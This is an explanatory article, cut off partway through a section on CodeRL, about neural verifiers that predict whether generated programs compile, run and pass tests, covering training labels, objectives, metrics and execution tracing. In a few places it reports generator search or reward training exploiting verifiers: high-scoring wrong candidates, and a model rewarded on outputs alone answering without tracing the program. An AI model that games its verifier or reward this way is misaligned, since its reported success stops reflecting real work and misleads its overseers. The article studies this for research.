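# Learned verifiers that predict whether generated code will compile, run and pass its tests

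## What is a learned verifier for code, and why not simply run the tests?

A learned verifier for code is a neural network that takes a programming problem and a candidate program and predicts, without executing the program, what would happen if someone ran it against tests. Researchers train the verifier on programs they have already executed so that it can score programs nobody has executed. They use the scores to choose among many programs that a language model has written for one problem, or to reward a language model during training. The model that writes the programs is usually called the generator, and each program it writes for a problem is a candidate.

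### One problem and four candidates

APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 problems from coding websites, includes a small task that Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022) reprint in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*. The task is to write a function, `next_perfect_square`, that returns the first perfect square greater than its integer argument. The problem statement gives one example: for 6, the answer is 9. Suppose a generator produces these four candidates, each after a line that imports Python's `math` module:

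```
# Candidate A
def next_perfect_square(n)
    if n < 0:
        return 0
    return (math.isqrt(n) + 1) ** 2

# Candidate B
def next_perfect_square(n):
    return (int(math.sqrt(n)) + 1) ** 2

# Candidate C
def next_perfect_square(n):
    if n < 0:
        return 0
    return math.ceil(math.sqrt(n)) ** 2

# Candidate D
def next_perfect_square(n):
    if n < 0:
        return 0
    return (math.isqrt(n) + 1) ** 2
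```

The benchmark checks the function on four inputs: 6, 36, 0 and −5.

| Candidate | 6 (expected 9) | 36 (expected 49) | 0 (expected 1) | −5 (expected 0) | Execution outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | – | – | compile error |
| B | 9 | 49 | 1 | crash | runtime error |
| C | 9 | 36 | 0 | 0 | failed test |
| D | 9 | 49 | 1 | 0 | all tests passed |

A is D without the colon at the end of its first line, so it doesn't compile. B takes the square root of a negative number and crashes. C rounds the root up, which works for 6 but gives the wrong answer whenever the input is a perfect square. The last column uses the four outcomes that Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) adopted as labels in *CodeRL*. Inala and colleagues also group failures more coarsely into execution errors, where the program crashes or doesn't compile, and intent errors, where it runs but gives the wrong output.

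The test on 6 is an example test, which appears in the problem statement. The other three are hidden tests, which are kept back for grading. Le and colleagues note that hidden tests tend to be more thorough and to include corner cases. Passing the examples therefore guarantees little. Here B, C and D all pass the example, but only D is right.

### Why choosing matters

A language model writes a program one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, uses those probabilities to pick one at random, and adds it to the program. Repeating the process usually gives a different program. Raising a setting called temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They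 found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt per problem and at 0.8 with a hundred, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a benchmark from the same paper (pass@1). With a hundred attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct program for 70.2% of them (pass@100). Pass@100 assumes an oracle that picks out the correct program. Without one, a user who cannot tell the hundred programs apart is about as well off as with a single attempt.

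Generators have improved greatly since 2021, but there is still a gap between a single attempt and the best of several. Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) ran their repair system, *Kozuchi Agent*, eight times on each of 500 real GitHub issues. A single run solved between 334 and 343 issues, while 408 were solved by at least one of the eight. Their selector, which runs each attempt's generated tests against all the other attempts, reached 376, a little over half the gain possible with perfect selection. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), which covers recovering source code from compiled programs, a perfect choice among 100 candidates beats a random one by 16.3 to 33.4 percentage points. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* that developers normally apply one patch, so the gap affects them directly.

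One way to choose a candidate without tests or extra training, and with little extra compute, is to keep the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability when the generator wrote it. For Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on standalone functions, Chen and colleagues report that 37.7% of problems are solved with one sample, 44.5% when this rule picks from a hundred, and 77.5% when the oracle picks. The rule helps somewhat, but most of the gap between a single sample and the oracle remains. A learned verifier has to do better than this rule to justify training it.

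### Reasons not to run the code

Often there are no tests. Chen and colleagues give the example of autocomplete, where a programmer types a description of a function and wants one suggestion back before anyone has written tests for it. Training data has the same problem. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) describes self-contained programs with tests as scarce even in curated collections of competition problems. Writing tests by hand does not scale, and automatically generated tests often cover too few cases.

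Missing dependencies are a second obstacle, and perhaps the hardest to overcome for real projects. A program that belongs to a larger project needs compatible versions of the project's libraries to run. *DeployBench* (2026) lists version drift, system libraries and GPU drivers among the causes of trouble. An automated set-up tool in *HerAgent* (2026) configured 42 of 96 Python repositories in one attempt, while the strongest earlier method configured 9 in five attempts. Installation can also look complete when it is not. In *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), AI agents matched the GPU software correctly in 79.5% to 93.2% of cases, but the repositories' own code then ran on a single GPU in only 41.9% to 48.8%. Even when the set-up works, storing and distributing a separate container image for each task is a burden. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the containers with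 a language model trained as a "virtual test runner", which reads the patch and the text of the tests and predicts the test report.

Inala and colleagues add that much code is unfinished, and a programmer may want suggestions halfway through a change, when the project cannot run. This is a fair motivation, but their experiments do not test it. They measured their verifier on APPS, HumanEval and MBPP (a set of basic Python problems), where every problem is self-contained and comes with tests. This limitation is partly unavoidable, because somebody has to run the program to check whether a prediction was right. The measured accuracy of learned verifiers therefore comes mostly from settings where execution was possible.

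Running generated code can also be unsafe, because a program may delete files or send data over the network. Chen and colleagues built a sandbox with an isolated container and firewall rules before they ran anything Codex wrote. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a test runner of about twenty lines and warns that a production version needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits, network isolation and a security review. Since sandboxes exist, the objection is to the effort of setting one up, which matters less for a large laboratory than for a small team or an editor plug-in.

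Finally, tests take time. According to *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), running a large test suite on each candidate becomes the bottleneck when there are hundreds or thousands of candidates per problem. A learned verifier's running time depends on the length of the candidate, not on the number of tests.

### The obvious objection

On a benchmark, "correct" means that the program passes the full test suite, so running the suite cannot produce a wrong verdict. A learned verifier can be wrong, and its mistakes are hard to anticipate. Orlanski and colleagues point out that running fewer tests predictably misses more bugs, while a learned score may be high for a program with an obvious defect. For example, a network could plausibly give nearly the same score to A and D, which differ by a colon.

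Filtering generated programs with even a few tests can greatly improve accuracy, so a learned verifier's predictions should not replace tests that are available. On the introductory problems in APPS, Codex had a pass@1 of 4.14%. When Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per problem and kept those that passed the three example tests, pass@1 rose to 22.78%. At least one of the 1,000 samples was correct for 25.02% of the problems, which is the most that any filter could have achieved.

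The objection seems right wherever a good suite exists and runs quickly. It is weaker elsewhere, because execution shows only whether code passes the tests that are run. If the suite left out −5, B would count as correct, and if it contained only the example, C would too. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) observe in *SWE-RM* that tests from real repositories are often overly specific, and that some have nothing to do with the issue in question. Choosing by a handful of visible tests can also miss a correct candidate. In *How Much Evidence Should a Coding Agent's Self-Correction Carry?* (2026), selecting among eight candidates by four public tests scored 27.0% on one benchmark, compared with 31.2% for the best possible choice, and 71.4% on another, compared with 75.4%. But bad tests do not automatically favour the learned verifier, because its training labels come from tests and have the same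 gaps.

Tests and learned verifiers can be used together. Anthropic combined them to score 82% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, the set of GitHub issues that Bahrami and colleagues used. According to R&D World, the company sampled several attempts, discarded patches that broke visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Learned verifiers can also help without any code being run. Shum and colleagues raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's score on the same benchmark from 67.0% to 74.6% by using one to choose among 32 attempts.

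### How to measure a verifier

Suppose a verifier gives program A a score of 0.1, B 0.4, C 0.8 and D 0.7. It has ranked C, which is wrong, above D, the only correct program.

Pass@k describes the generator and ignores these scores. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates passes all tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing a larger pool of N candidates per problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing

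pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

averaged over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k picks are wrong. With the four candidates above, N is 4 and c is 1, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or one half.

Best-of-n accuracy measures how often the highest-scoring of n candidates is correct, so it depends on both the generator and the verifier. Orlanski and colleagues average this over every possible draw from the pool. For n = 2 there are six possible pairs, and the correct candidate, D, has the higher score in two of them, A with D and B with D, so the accuracy is one third.

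| Candidates drawn | pass@k | best-of-n accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

As the number of candidates grows, pass@k can only rise, but best-of-n accuracy can fall because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong program that the verifier scores too highly.

AUROC is the chance that a random correct candidate scores above a random incorrect one. D scores above A and B and below C, so the AUROC is 2/3, whereas guessing would give 0.5. Papers often pool candidates from many problems before computing AUROC, as Shum and colleagues do with 32 attempts at each of 500 issues. A verifier that only separates easy problems from hard ones can reach a high pooled AUROC and still be useless for choosing between two candidates for the same problem.

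A verifier is well calibrated if its scores, read as probabilities, match how often programs are correct. If it gives ten programs a score of 0.9 and only six are correct, it is overconfident by 0.3. Expected calibration error groups programs by score, takes the gap between the average score and the fraction correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Add a second group of ten programs with a score of 0.2, two of them correct, and the error is (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the ranking, so a badly calibrated verifier can still choose well. Poor calibration matters little when the verifier is only used to pick the highest-scoring program, and more when the score itself serves as a reward.

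### Rewards, values and hidden states

In reinforcement learning, a generator is called a policy because it assigns probabilities to possible next actions, which here are tokens. A finished program receives a reward, which Le and colleagues set at −1.0 for a compile error, −0.6 for a runtime error, −0.3 for a failed test and +1.0 for passing every test. Training with rewards from an automatic check, such as running tests, is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training makes the tokens of highly rewarded programs more likely. It commonly subtracts a baseline from each reward first, such as the reward of a reference program for the same problem. If the reference program is B, with a reward of −0.6, then C's reward of −0.3 becomes +0.3, and C becomes more likely even though it is wrong. The value of an unfinished program is the reward it can be expected to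 receive once finished. C and D are identical up to the `return` in their last line, so they have the same value up to that point, and the value ought to drop once C continues with `math.ceil`. A learned verifier that guides a generator in training or sampling is called a critic.

In all of these networks, every layer computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state, which is typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long and depends on the token and its context. In a generator, the context is all the preceding text, and a final step turns the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. A small classifier with four outputs, trained on execution outcomes, can replace that final step and turn the same kind of vector into a probability for each outcome. Because every token has a vector, the classifier can also make a prediction halfway through a program. If the network's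 own weights stay fixed and only the classifier is trained, the classifier is called a probe.

### From mathematics to code

The method comes from work on school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a generator on 7,500 word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the one the verifier scored highest became the answer. Later papers such as *V-STaR* (2024) call this kind of verifier an outcome-supervised reward model. With enough training data, the verifier improved results about as much as using a generator thirty times larger, but it didn't help when there were few training problems.

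Several of their side results matter for code. A verifier that made a prediction after every token learned more slowly than one that judged only the complete solution, but ended up better. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, from which Cobbe and colleagues inferred that the verifier may rely on fairly coarse heuristics rather than thorough checking. Accuracy rose with the number of sampled solutions up to 400, then began to fall. They suspected that a wider search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier, as candidate C does in the table above.

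In 2022 two groups applied the idea to general Python programs. Failed programs can be labeled in more detail than wrong solutions to arithmetic word problems, which mostly just end in the wrong number, because a program can crash in many ways or return a list instead of an integer. Inala and colleagues trained a verifier called CodeRanker to predict the kind of failure, and Le and colleagues used theirs as a critic to train the generator.

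## How does a network learn to predict the way a program will fail?

To train a verifier, researchers sample candidate programs for problems that come with tests, run each program once, and store the outcome with the problem and the code. The verifier then trains on these records. Researchers have to deal with sandboxes, dependencies and slow test suites only when they run the programs, before training begins.

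### From sampled programs to labels

For CodeRanker, Inala and colleagues sampled 100 programs per training problem in APPS from each of four generators. These were Codex, the open model GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, and two sizes of the related GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion and 125 million. They first fine-tuned the three open models, which means that they trained them further on APPS itself, but they stopped after two passes through the data. A generator trained for longer writes less varied programs, and a verifier needs both right and wrong attempts to learn from. Running the samples gave roughly these counts:

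| Generator | Correct | Intent errors | Execution errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70,000 | 180,000 | 140,000 |
| GPT-J | 20,000 | 210,000 | 150,000 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 10,000 | 170,000 | 200,000 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 10,000 | 150,000 | 220,000 |

Programs from weaker generators crash more often and are rarely correct, which makes the network harder to train. On the data from GPT-Neo 125M, a network that always predicted "wrong" would be 97% accurate but useless for choosing a program. Inala and colleagues used the usual remedy, which is to weight each class so that mistakes on rare classes count for more. A common weight is N / (K × n), where N is the number of examples, K the number of classes and n the size of the class. With the three classes in the table, a correct program from Codex would get a weight of 1.9 and one from GPT-Neo 125M a weight of 12.7.

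Class weights make the network train as if all classes were equally common, so its scores for correctness are higher than the real frequency of correct programs. This hurts the calibration of the scores more than their ranking of programs.

Researchers must keep some problems out of training to test the verifier on them. They also have to keep all candidate programs for a problem on the same side of the split. Otherwise a verifier could train on 90 attempts at a problem and then judge the other ten by their resemblance to those 90. Inala and colleagues held back 600 problems.

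### When the labels are wrong

When the tests miss a bug, the label is wrong. If the only test inputs for `next_perfect_square` were 6 and −5, candidate C would get the label "correct", and the verifier would learn to accept rounding the root up.

Correct programs can also be labeled as failures, either because a test has the wrong expected output or because the checker is too strict. The APPS reference solution for this problem is `return n>=0 and (int(n**0.5)+1)**2`. For −5 it returns `False`, where the tests expect 0. The solution passes because Python treats the two as equal, but a checker that also compared types would label it a failure.

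When correct programs are rare, a few weak tests can make many of the "correct" labels wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates are correct, and that the tests accept all 10 and reject 90% of the others. Nine incorrect programs also pass, so almost half of the 19 programs labelled correct are mislabelled. If only 2 of the 100 candidates were correct, more than four in five of the programs labelled correct would be mislabelled.

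Whether this ruins the ranking depends on which programs slip through. Let p be the true probability that a candidate is correct, a the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and b the share of incorrect ones. A perfectly trained verifier would then predict

b + (a − b) × p

instead of p. As long as a is larger than b, this still rises with p, so the scores are off but the order is right. The argument assumes, however, that every incorrect program has the same chance b of passing. Weak tests mostly let through programs that are nearly right, such as C, and a verifier trained on them will tend to overrate exactly the candidates that are hardest to tell from a correct one.

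Researchers therefore screen the tests before using them. To build the *Aletheia* testbed, Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept a competition problem only if its tests accepted more than 90% of the user solutions known to be right and rejected more than 90% of those known to be wrong. They also dropped problems with fewer than five tests, which left 4,903 problems. This standard is sensible, but the arithmetic above shows that a test suite could meet it and still produce many false positives when the generator is weak.

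Labels can also vary from run to run, for example when a program uses random numbers or finishes close to the time limit. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that judges newly written unit tests. The researchers ran the tests in their source projects twice to check that the results were stable and discarded any that took more than 30 seconds.

### Four training objectives

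There are several ways to turn the labels into a training signal. Let x be the text of a problem and one candidate, and let h be the hidden state the network uses to summarize x.

The most direct method is to classify outcomes. The network has a vector of learned numbers w for each outcome, and computes

P(y | x) = exp(w_y · h) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h)

where y is one outcome and the sum runs over all of them. Training lowers the loss −c_y log P(y | x), where y is now the outcome that actually occurred and c_y its class weight. At the time of use, the score of a candidate is P(correct | x), and the probabilities of the various failures go unused. CodeRanker works this way, and so does the critic that Le and colleagues trained on the four outcomes from compile error to all tests passed.

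A second approach only compares candidates. It takes its form from a model of paired contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The network gives each candidate a single number r(x), with no upper or lower limit. For a correct candidate x⁺ and an incorrect candidate x⁻ for the same problem, the model sets

P(x⁺ beats x⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x⁻) − r(x⁺)))

and training lowers −log P. If the correct candidate D has a score of 0.8 and the incorrect candidate C has 1.4, P is 0.35 and the loss is 1.04, compared with 0.69 if the scores were equal. Training will raise D and lower C until the order is right, and then go on widening the gap with less and less force.

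Bradley–Terry training needs no class weights, because every pair contains one correct and one incorrect program. But adding the same number to every score for a problem doesn't change the loss, so the scores can't show whether all the candidates are bad. Problems without a correct candidate also drop out of the training data, because they yield no pairs. Codex wrote a correct program for only 24.1% of the APPS test problems when given 100 attempts at each, so training on problems this hard would lose about three quarters of them.

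If the verifier is itself a language model, researchers can simply ask it whether the program is correct and look at the first token of its answer. Before a language model computes probabilities it assigns every token a raw number, here written ℓ. The score is

exp(ℓ_YES) / (exp(ℓ_YES) + exp(ℓ_NO))

and training raises it for correct candidates and lowers it for incorrect ones. Mathematically this is classification with two outcomes. The practical difference is that the classifier is already there. The model learned during its general training what "yes" means after a question, whereas a new classification layer starts from random numbers.

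All three methods produce a score in one pass over the text. A verifier can instead write out its reasoning and end with a verdict, and training then rewards the verdict if it is right. Venkatkrishna and colleagues present a problem with a list of two to five candidates, exactly one of which passes every test. The verifier writes some reasoning z and then the number o of the candidate it chooses. With p_n as the share of tests that candidate n passes, the reward is

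R(z, o) = 1 if o = argmax_n p_n, and 0 otherwise

with −1 for an answer in the wrong format. Training maximises the average reward over texts that the verifier itself writes. In the full version of their recipe, the verifier writes 16 answers to each list, and the method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the average of the 16. If four answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25, before a rescaling. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, there is nothing to learn from that list.

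Nobody checks the reasoning, so a verdict can be right for bad reasons, and the lists are so short that a random guess succeeds 32% of the time. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verifier has to write a long text for every judgement. But the verifier can work through an example input step by step before giving a verdict, which matters a good deal for predicting what code does.

### CodeRanker and its five kinds of label

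Inala and colleagues built CodeRanker on CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter network that had been trained on code and its documentation and cannot write programs. CodeBERT reads the problem and program together, up to a total of 512 tokens, and anything past that limit is cut off. The hidden state of each token depends on the text on both sides of it. The classification layer uses the hidden state of a special token at the start, which summarizes all the text the network reads.

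The experiment compared five ways to label the same programs. The simplest marks each program only as right or wrong. The others divide the failures into types. Execution errors include undefined names, list indexes out of range and timeouts. Intent errors include missing output, output of the wrong type and integers that are off by at most 10. For the largest and smallest generators, the table gives the share of the 600 validation problems solved by the top-scoring program out of 100.

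| Labels | Codex | GPT-Neo 125M |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier (random choice) | 26.0% | 1.4% |
| Correct or wrong | 37.6% | 4.2% |
| Correct, intent error, execution error | 39.6% | 5.7% |
| Same, with nine kinds of intent error | 36.5% | 6.5% |
| Same, with ten kinds of execution error | 38.6% | 5.7% |
| Ten kinds of execution error, plus the line of the crash | 37.1% | 6.5% |

To predict the line, the network compares a learned vector s with the hidden state t_i of each line break in the program:

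P(line i) = exp(s · t_i) / Σ_j exp(s · t_j)

An extra line break at the beginning stands for "no crash", and one at the end stands for a crash in the part of the program that did not fit.

Finer labels clearly helped with the small generator. Inala and colleagues suggest that harder classification tasks keep a network from overfitting when most of the data are wrong programs. That seems plausible, since binary labels put 370,000 failed programs in a single class. The pattern was less clear for Codex, where three classes did best but right-or-wrong labels beat two of the finer schemes. The differences are at most three percentage points, or about 19 problems, and the experiments have no error bars because repeated training was too expensive, so the exact order is unreliable.

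The paper is inconsistent about which labels work best for the two smallest generators. In the text, Inala and colleagues say that labels with nine intent errors are best for GPT-Neo 1.3B and labels with crash lines are best for GPT-Neo 125M, but their summary table shows the reverse. The detailed results fit the table better. For GPT-Neo 125M, the two schemes tie at 6.5%, but 58.9% of the chosen programs in the main results ran without a crash, which matches the figure for intent labels and not the 87.6% for crash-line labels. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, 85.6% of the chosen programs ran, which fits a verifier trained to spot crashes.

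With the best labels for each generator, GPT-J's success rate rose from 5.1% to 11.0% and GPT-Neo 1.3B's from 2.6% to 8.0%. GPT-Neo 125M with its verifier solved more problems than GPT-J alone, a model almost 50 times its size. Choosing programs by the generator's own probabilities had helped Codex-S a little, but for GPT-Neo 125M it was slightly worse than choosing at random (1.0% against 1.4%). Larger verifiers were no better than CodeBERT. One based on GPT-Neo 1.3B reached 38.6% on Codex's programs, although its training became unstable and stopped early. The example tests in the problem statements mattered little, since a verifier trained and used without them still reached 38.0%.

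### From validation to harder and different problems

On the 5,000 test problems of APPS, the gain nearly vanished. Codex rose from 3.8% to 4.5%, which is 35 more problems. This is partly because Inala and colleagues chose the validation set from problems for which Codex had written at least one correct program in 100, so a perfect verifier would have scored 100% on it, compared with 24.1% on the test set. But CodeRanker also closed less of the distance between a random and a perfect choice, 3% on the test set compared with 18% on validation. The test problems are harder, and programs written for them also seem to be harder for the verifier to judge.

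CodeRanker did better on two other benchmarks, although it had no training on either. It raised Codex's score from 26.3% to 32.3% on HumanEval and from 36.4% to 41.8% on MBPP. At a lower sampling temperature of 0.2, the HumanEval score rose from 35.2% to 42.7%, but the MBPP score fell from 47.2% to 46.8%. Inala and colleagues attribute the fall to the small gap between the scores for one attempt and a hundred. Still, perfect selection would have scored 70.0% on MBPP, about 23 points more than Codex scored without CodeRanker.

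A verifier also depends on whose programs it trained on. Inala and colleagues tested verifiers across generators and drew the results as a heat map. For Codex's programs on the validation problems, the figures behind it are:

| Verifier trained on programs from | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No verifier | 26.0% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 27.3% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 26.9% |
| GPT-J | 28.3% |
| Codex | 39.6% |
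| A quarter of each data set | 39.1% |
| All four data sets | 42.3% |

Verifiers trained only on other generators' programs helped very little, probably because their training data included none of Codex's own programs rather than because it had fewer correct ones. The mixed set with a quarter of all the programs did include some of Codex's. It contained about 27,500 correct programs, not many more than the 20,000 from GPT-J, yet its verifier did almost as well as the one trained on all the Codex data. The full mixture did best, so programs from cheaper generators are useful as an addition.

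### Why crashes are easier to predict than wrong outputs

Inala and colleagues also counted how often the chosen program ran on all the tests without an error, whether or not its output was right. For Codex on the APPS test set, this share rose from 59.6% to 73.4%, while the share of correct programs rose by only 0.7 points. Dividing the share of correct programs by the share that ran gives a rough idea of how well CodeRanker chose among programs that do not crash.

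| Codex's programs on | Ran, random choice | Ran, CodeRanker's choice | Correct among those that ran, random | Correct among those that ran, CodeRanker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS validation | 69.7% | 87.0% | 37% | 46% |
| APPS test | 59.6% | 73.4% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| HumanEval | 77.0% | 86.6% | 34% | 37% |
| MBPP | 74.8% | 93.2% | 49% | 45% |

Among programs that ran, CodeRanker's choices were correct no more often than random ones on the APPS test set and MBPP, so its gain there could have come entirely from avoiding crashes. This comparison is somewhat unfair to CodeRanker, because problems on which many candidates crash are probably hard, and replacing a crash with a running program on those problems seldom yields a correct answer. Still, there is little sign in these two rows that CodeRanker could tell right output from wrong.

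Many crashes have causes that are visible in the program's text. Inala and colleagues show a program that uses `base` in the expression `int(str(n[0]) * n[1], base)` but never defines it. A network can learn to notice an undefined name in the way it learns grammar. The verifier trained on crash-line labels correctly predicted an undefined name on line 1.

Another printed program, `pillow`, compares the rest of a string with the letter "B" and returns `False` where the right answer is `True`. The right-or-wrong verifier classified it as correct. Nothing in the code looks odd, so to find the mistake a reader has to understand the problem, pick an input, work out what the function returns, and compare that with the right answer. Some crashes take the same effort to find, such as Candidate B's, which happens only on negative numbers and has no visible sign in the code.

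Bruches and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different task. Their RM-RF takes a source file, its existing tests and one new test. Without running anything, it predicts whether the tests will compile and run with the new one added, whether they will execute more lines of the source file, and whether they will catch more of the bugs that a tool has planted in it. For training, they collected 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go and labelled them by running the code. Undefined names and invalid calls were relatively easy for the network to detect. Missing dependencies and duplicate definitions were hard, perhaps because the evidence is often in a file that the network is not given.

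Their best model, with 7 billion parameters, reached an average F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.59 without the extra training. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found, and a perfect score is 1. On tests that newer language models had written for other projects, the model's F1 for predicting whether a test runs fell from 0.69 to between 0.55 and 0.57. Training on the size of the gains in coverage and bugs caught, instead of yes-or-no labels, gave an F1 of 0.61 to 0.64 on those tests.

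RM-RF's totals come close to the true ones mostly by luck, though Bruches and colleagues cite them as part of their case that it can stand in for real test runs. When tests written by the model GPT-OSS-120B were run, 30% proved useful, and RM-RF predicted 29%. But it predicted 40% for Go, where the true figure was 56%, and 18% for Java, where it was 2%, so the errors cancelled out. RM-RF does save time, since a version with 22 billion parameters judged all the examples in under three hours, while building and running the projects took several days. This speed would suit a first filter that removes obviously bad tests before anyone runs the rest.

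### What can be predicted in principle

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as returning the next perfect square for every integer. So no verifier, learned or otherwise, can correctly judge whether every program is correct.

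A learned verifier only has to predict whether a program will pass a finite number of tests within a time limit. This question is decidable, because anyone can settle it by running the program until the time is up. A program that loops forever gets the same label as one that is merely too slow, as in CodeRanker's data. But the question can still take a lot of computation to answer. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems inherently need more time than others, and one such problem is whether a given program will finish within a given number of steps. No method that answers correctly for every program can be much faster than running the program.

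When a network reads a candidate program once, the amount of computation it does depends on the length of the text. A one-line loop can repeat a billion times, so for some short programs the network cannot do enough computation to determine the outcome.

Both results concern the worst case, but most programs that people or generators write are far from it. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 C programs from a competition for verification software and asked whether each would stop on all inputs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, would have come second and third in the competition if they had answered only when ten attempts agreed. Accuracy fell on longer programs. When GPT-5 correctly predicted that a program could run forever, it described a valid endless path as proof in only 41% of cases.

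Reasoning before answering made a large difference in a smaller test, reported in *CWM* (2025). Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team assembled 230 short Python programs, half of which never stop, and had their own model predict whether each one would stop. It scored 37% when it had to answer at once, which is worse than always answering "stops", and 94% when it could reason first.

Networks that answer at once can still learn a lot from statistical regularities. In *Regression Language Models for Code*, Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model to read a program and output a number such as its peak memory use. For solutions to APPS problems, the rank correlation between predicted and actual memory use was above 0.9, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among solutions to the same problem, the median correlation was only about 0.54. Much of the overall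 correlation therefore came from recognising which problems need a lot of memory. Choosing between candidate solutions depends on the comparison within a problem, although for some problems there was little to predict because all the solutions used nearly the same amount of memory.

### Teaching models to trace execution

A network can learn to go through a program line by line if reading it once is not enough. Code World Model, the 32-billion-parameter model from *CWM*, trained on recorded runs of more than 120 million Python functions. Each record alternates between the line Python executes and the values of the local variables afterwards. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes Code World Model as the first openly available language model to train on such records on a large scale.

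On CruxEval, a benchmark that asks for the output of short Python functions, Code World Model was right 58% of the time when it had to answer in one step. Writing out the full trace raised this to 88%, and reasoning freely in English raised it to 94% but used more than twice as many tokens. In a separate experiment with smaller models, adding traces to the training data raised output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of real GitHub issues that the model could fix barely changed (18.6% before, 18.4% after). Knowing what code does and being able to repair it appear less closely linked than one might hope.

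Tracing also brings back computation that a learned verifier was meant to avoid. On CruxEval, each step of a trace took about 23 tokens, so the model can trace about 5,700 steps within its limit of 131,000 tokens. Python runs that many in a few milliseconds. One remedy is to update a single scratchpad instead of writing down every state, which according to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* also makes the predictions more accurate.

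*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where the traces of Code World Model go wrong. Some exceeded the token limit. Many of the other failures involved strings, which made up 46% of the outputs in CruxEval but 73% of the wrong answers. When Rahmani nested five simple functions inside each other, the model was always right for numbers, lists and other types, but only 25% of the time for strings. A likely cause is that language models process text in chunks of several characters, and the same characters can fall into different chunks depending on their neighbours. A model searching a string for a separator may miss it because the separator has merged with the letters next to it.

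Long programs caused a different kind of error. In a test that shuffled the values of five variables up to 128 times, the model's accuracy fell sharply after 64 steps. The model had copied the next line of the program incorrectly, which made every later state wrong. Its arithmetic was mostly correct, and when Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, accuracy after 128 steps was 90%.

Models can also learn execution through rewards. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, recorded traces of synthetic Python programs and turned them into questions, such as which line runs next or what value a variable has afterwards. For a program and an input, the reward is

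R = 2 × ((1 − α) × R_output + α × R_steps)

where R_output is 1 if the predicted output is right and 0 otherwise, R_steps is the share of questions about intermediate steps that the model answers correctly, and α is 0.5. A model that gets the output right and 6 of 10 questions earns 1.6. One that gets every step right and then the wrong output earns 1.0.

This raised the average of a 7-billion-parameter model on tests of execution reasoning from 60.8 to 80.8, slightly above a model of the same family more than four times as large. Rewarding the output alone brought the model to 83.5% on CruxEval outputs, but it scored only 51.4% on questions about which path the program takes, hardly more than before training. It had learned to give right answers without following the program. Training with the questions about steps raised the path score to 73.0%. The benefit for writing code was smaller.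 After further training with unit tests as the reward, the model averaged 57.1 on code generation, compared with 53.9 for one that had skipped the execution training.

ExecVerify and Code World Model both predict what a program does with a known input. A verifier has to judge a candidate without seeing the hidden tests, so it must also work out which inputs matter and what the correct outputs are. Before training ExecVerify, Tang and colleagues also removed every program that crashed or timed out, so the model practised only on programs that run.

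## How do a critic's hidden states become values for single tokens?

CodeRanker gives each finished program one score, which is enough for choosing among candidates, but training a generator calls for finer feedback. Candidate C for `next_perfect_square` is wrong only because of `math.ceil` in its last line, but a single reward for the whole program counts equally against every token, including those that correctly handle negative numbers. In CodeRL (2022), Le and colleagues used a critic's hidden states to give each token its own weight. Their generator had 770 million parameters and solved about 2% of the APPS test problems in one attempt. Generators have changed greatly since then, but CodeRL's method is still a clear example of what values for single tokens can and cannot mean.

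### Rewards and a baseline

The generator is a version of CodeT5, a language model for code. It first trains on human-written solutions by learning to predict each next token. Le and colleagues found that it usually overfit after about ten passes through APPS. They then trained it for ten more passes, combining this training with reinforcement learning on programs the generator had written.

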